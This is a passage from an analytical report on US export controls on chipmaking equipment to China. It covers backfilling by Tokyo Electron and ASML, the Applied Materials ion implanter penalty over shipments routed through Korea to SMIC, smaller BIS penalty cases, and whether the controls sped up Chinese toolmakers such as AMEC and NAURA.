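American officials had approved many of the sales to SMIC. Two toolmakers gave the committee their records of licence applications for SMIC and its affiliates. Both sets of records start in January 2021, and one ends in September 2024 and the other in December 2024. Officials approved 149 of the 262 applications and refused 27. The rest were pending or returned without a decision. The approvals were probably for equipment to make older chips, though the records don't identify the goods.

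### Did Japanese and Dutch suppliers take the lost orders?

The committee's main evidence for backfilling is that American and foreign sales to restricted companies moved in opposite directions.

| Sales to Chinese companies already restricted at the time | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam and KLA | About $1.8 billion | $0.79 billion |
| Tokyo Electron and ASML | Under $1.4 billion | $4.21 billion |

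American sales fell by about $1 billion, while Tokyo Electron's and ASML's rose by at least $2.8 billion. Most of the foreign gain therefore can't be a simple transfer of orders that American companies used to fill. (One of the committee's footnotes contradicts its main text, saying that American sales on this measure grew by 16%.)

The foreign increase is also partly a result of how the committee counted. If a Japanese company sold YMTC $500 million of etchers a year both before and after Washington listed the chipmaker in December 2022, its restricted sales would appear to rise from zero to $500 million, even if it took no orders from Lam.

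Using the same list of customers throughout avoids this problem and makes the American and foreign toolmakers look much more alike. In 2024, companies that were restricted by February 2025 provided 20% of worldwide revenue for Lam and KLA, and 19% for Tokyo Electron and ASML. Companies already restricted when they bought provided 2% of revenue for the American pair and 9% for the foreign pair. American toolmakers made most of their sales to these customers before Washington listed them, while foreign toolmakers often kept selling afterwards.

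The evidence varies by type of tool:

- **Lithography.** China's share of the scanners ASML sold, by number, rose from 29% in 2022 to 59% in 2024. None of this was backfilling for American companies. China did replace one ASML model with another. After the Dutch government restricted the newest immersion scanners, Chinese orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled in a year.
- **Etch, deposition and cleaning.** Backfilling is most plausible here. Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion of equipment to restricted companies in 2024, enough in principle to cover the whole American decline. But the committee did not publish its sales by tool, and some of that money was probably for resist tracks, in which American companies barely compete.
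- **Ion implantation.** Applied's own staff expected foreign rivals to take its orders from SMIC, as the penalty case below describes.
- **Metrology and inspection.** The committee collected no data from KLA's Japanese competitors Hitachi High-Tech and Lasertec, so any backfilling by them is missing. The same is true of smaller deposition suppliers such as Kokusai and ASM International.

Tokyo Electron's and ASML's sales to restricted companies seem to have fallen in early 2025, to below their 2024 level but still above their 2022 level. The committee could not tell whether the two suppliers had changed their policy or only delayed some deliveries.

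### American tools made outside America

American toolmakers also kept some of their Chinese business by supplying it from other countries. CSIS compared the three largest American companies' equipment sales to China with official data on US exports of such equipment to China. In 2016 the sales were 1.1 times the exports, so nearly all the equipment shipped from the United States. The ratio rose to 1.6 in 2021 and 3.1 in 2024, so by 2024 only about a third of the equipment, by value, came from the United States.

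Costs and tax may explain some of the move abroad, but people in the industry told CSIS that much of it began as a legal way to avoid the controls. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told investors in 2020 that a new American rule would affect tools the company made in California. KLA also had factories in Israel and Singapore. Later rules covered more foreign-made tools, but some Chinese customers now ask suppliers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens off their orders.

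A maker of etchers or ion implanters can build its machines in modules and finish them elsewhere, while production of lithography scanners is harder to relocate. Applied Materials tried this with implanters for SMIC, which led to the largest penalty yet over chipmaking equipment.

### The 56 ion implanters

Applied built most of each implanter, a machine that fires ions into silicon, in Gloucester, Massachusetts. The outer enclosure and wafer loader came from Singapore, and engineers assembled the machine at the customer's fab.

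BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) reports, based on internal emails, that Applied began planning a second production route through South Korea in spring 2020, when it expected restrictions on some Chinese customers. On 25 September, BIS told the company that it needed a licence to send SMIC certain equipment, including implanters. The next day, a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea.

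Under the new system, workers in Gloucester partly built each machine, then sent it to Korea with nearly all the parts needed to finish it. Workers there completed and tested it, then shipped it to SMIC. Applied's trade staff believed this work made the machine a Korean product. They applied "substantial transformation", a test from customs law that does not exist in the export rules. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block when a machine passed their checklist.

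Applied shipped 54 machines this way between March 2021 and June 2022 and attempted two more shipments. The equipment was worth $126 million in total. In February 2026 Applied agreed to pay $252.5 million, twice that value. BIS (2026) called this the legal maximum and its second-highest penalty ever. BIS also imposed a three-year ban on Applied's exports but suspended it on condition that the company pays the penalty and completes two audits.

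Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of the regulations. BIS accepted that the staff had misread the law, but its order also describes why they were rushing. Applied stood to lose $112–150 million a year in implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC stopped buying from it altogether. In January 2021 a manager wrote that competitors were "knocking on their door, telling them that they can deliver now". The maximum fine was only about a quarter of one year's business with SMIC, but losing the right to export would cost Applied far more.

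The emails are the best public evidence that foreign companies were ready to replace an American supplier of a particular tool. But they come from salespeople with a reason to exaggerate the competition, and SMIC never had to switch because Applied kept delivering. SMIC's managers also told Applied that implanters were the bottleneck in expanding one of its Beijing fabs. If they were right, withholding implanters, which rarely feature in debates about export controls, could have delayed the expansion, at least until another supplier delivered.

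### Brushes, flowmeters and filters

Three smaller cases from 2026 concern parts and supplies that reached SMIC without the necessary licences. BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* describes the first, and Global Sanctions' *US reaches settlement agreement with Solventum over unlawful liqui-cel exports* (2026) covers the second. BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2026) describes the conduct in the third, and KPMG (2026) reports the penalty.

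| Company | Goods | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte, a German builder of fabs | 884 items worth $2.85 million, mostly flowmeters and pressure sensors | Its Chinese subsidiary arranged for suppliers inside China to deliver them to SMIC Beijing in 2021–2022 | $1.5 million |
| Solventum, an American medical products company | 87 membrane contactors, used to remove gas from liquids | They went to SMIC South in 2023–2024, after BIS had partly suspended Solventum's licences | $1.6 million, for two charges |
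| Coastal PVA Technology, of California | Wafer-cleaning brushes worth $400,088 | 18 sales to two SMIC companies through Chinese distributors in 2021–2024, some shipped directly to SMIC | $1.7 million, suspended and waived after a year without violations |

None of these goods was on the American control list, and they needed a licence only because SMIC was the buyer. Coastal had no formal compliance policy and told BIS it had not known the rule. Exyte knew where the goods were going but did not realise that American law could cover a delivery from one Chinese company to another. It reported itself to BIS when it found out.

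Chinese distributors make such sales harder to check. A lawyer interviewed by Kharon (2026), a firm that researches sanctions risks, said exporters could once insist that distributors name the final customer. Some distributors may now refuse, because Beijing has told companies to ignore certain American sanctions.

BIS is responding with tougher enforcement. Payne and Sivakumar's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* advises toolmakers that officials now look closely at foreign assembly, servicing and software support. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) adds that fines are rising while the government does less to train exporters. This is odd, given that Coastal and Exyte both broke rules they didn't know about.

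Scanners are easier to track, because ASML sells few of them and analysts have estimated how many of each model China owns. Nobody has a comparable public count of implanters, let alone brushes. Most scanners ship from the Netherlands under Dutch law and would not normally appear in American penalties, so their absence from these American penalty cases proves little. Knowing where a scanner went also doesn't help if officials approved the sale or if its owner later moves it to an advanced line.

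Unlawful sales also appear small beside lawful ones, although the public record includes only the cases officials discovered. Applied's implanter sales were worth $126 million over about 15 months. In 2024 alone, the three American companies sold $786 million of equipment to customers already under some restriction, and Lam sold about four times that amount to companies that became restricted later. Better enforcement would therefore prevent a much smaller value of sales than earlier listings or stricter licensing would.

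### Did the controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

American and Chinese toolmakers have said that restrictions help Chinese toolmakers. Lam told investors in October 2026 that licensing rules had reduced its revenue in China and exposed it to more foreign competition. AMEC sees an opportunity in China's limited access to scanners. Both companies have an interest in this view, because Lam would gain from looser rules and AMEC wants investors to expect growth.

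CSIS replies that Beijing had decided to replace foreign equipment long before the US export controls. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap set targets of 50% local equipment for 90–32 nm production by 2020 and 30% for 20–14 nm by 2025. It also called for Chinese immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV scanners by 2030. China went on to dominate the manufacture of solar cells and the machines that make them, although the United States had placed no export controls on that equipment. CSIS concludes that how hard a product is to make predicts China's progress better than whether Washington restricts it.

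CSIS also points to American toolmakers' continued growth. Their revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere over 2016 to 2024 as a whole. CSIS says this was true in every year, but China's share of sales at Applied and Lam fell in both 2022 and 2023. Growth driven by stockpiling is also poor evidence that Chinese customers intend to keep buying American machines.

The accounts of China's two largest toolmakers allow a rough comparison of growth before and after October 2022.

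| Revenue, billion yuan | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | Growth a year, 2019–2022 | Growth a year, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMEC | 1.9 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 35% | 38% |
| NAURA | 4.1 | 14.7 | 29.8 | 54% | 43% |
| Both | 6.0 | 19.4 | 38.9 | 48% | 42% |

The two companies' combined sales grew at a slightly lower rate after the rules, which fits CSIS's view. But their annual sales rose by about 4.5 billion yuan a year before the rules and 9.7 billion a year after them, which fits the critics' view. NAURA's figures also include equipment for solar cells and batteries, which CSIS estimates at 18% of the company's revenue. Research spending at eight Chinese toolmakers also grew very fast throughout, but at a somewhat lower rate after 2021.

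Comparing Chinese toolmakers' growth before and after October 2022 is a poor way to measure the effect of American controls, because Chinese companies had been preparing for years. They were alarmed in April 2018, when Washington cut off ZTE, a telecommunications company. In 2019 YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, although no significant American control applied to it at the time. The campaign occupied more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers. Fear of controls may therefore have helped Chinese toolmakers well before the main controls existed.

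At the same time, Chinese chipmakers were building more fabs, and public money for toolmakers was growing. Stockpiling foreign machines may have temporarily reduced orders for Chinese ones, hiding some of the demand that the controls created. The 2022 rules also made it harder for Chinese toolmakers to get American components and advice, which would have slowed them even as their customers became more eager to buy.

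Comparing types of tool also doesn't show whether Chinese companies' slow progress is due to export controls or to the difficulty of the engineering. Chinese companies have made the least progress in some of the most tightly controlled machines, but governments chose to control those machines partly because they are hard to make.

The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim, which CSIS accepts, that the controls made Chinese chipmakers and officials more eager for local equipment. That eagerness mattered most in etch and deposition, where Chinese companies already had machines to offer.

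The Select Committee sees the same risk but argues that partial controls help Chinese toolmakers by letting them replace foreign machines one at a time. It says a ban on every type of tool would force them to replace everything at once, with fewer working fabs in which to test their machines. The allies have never tried such a ban on China, so the argument is untested.
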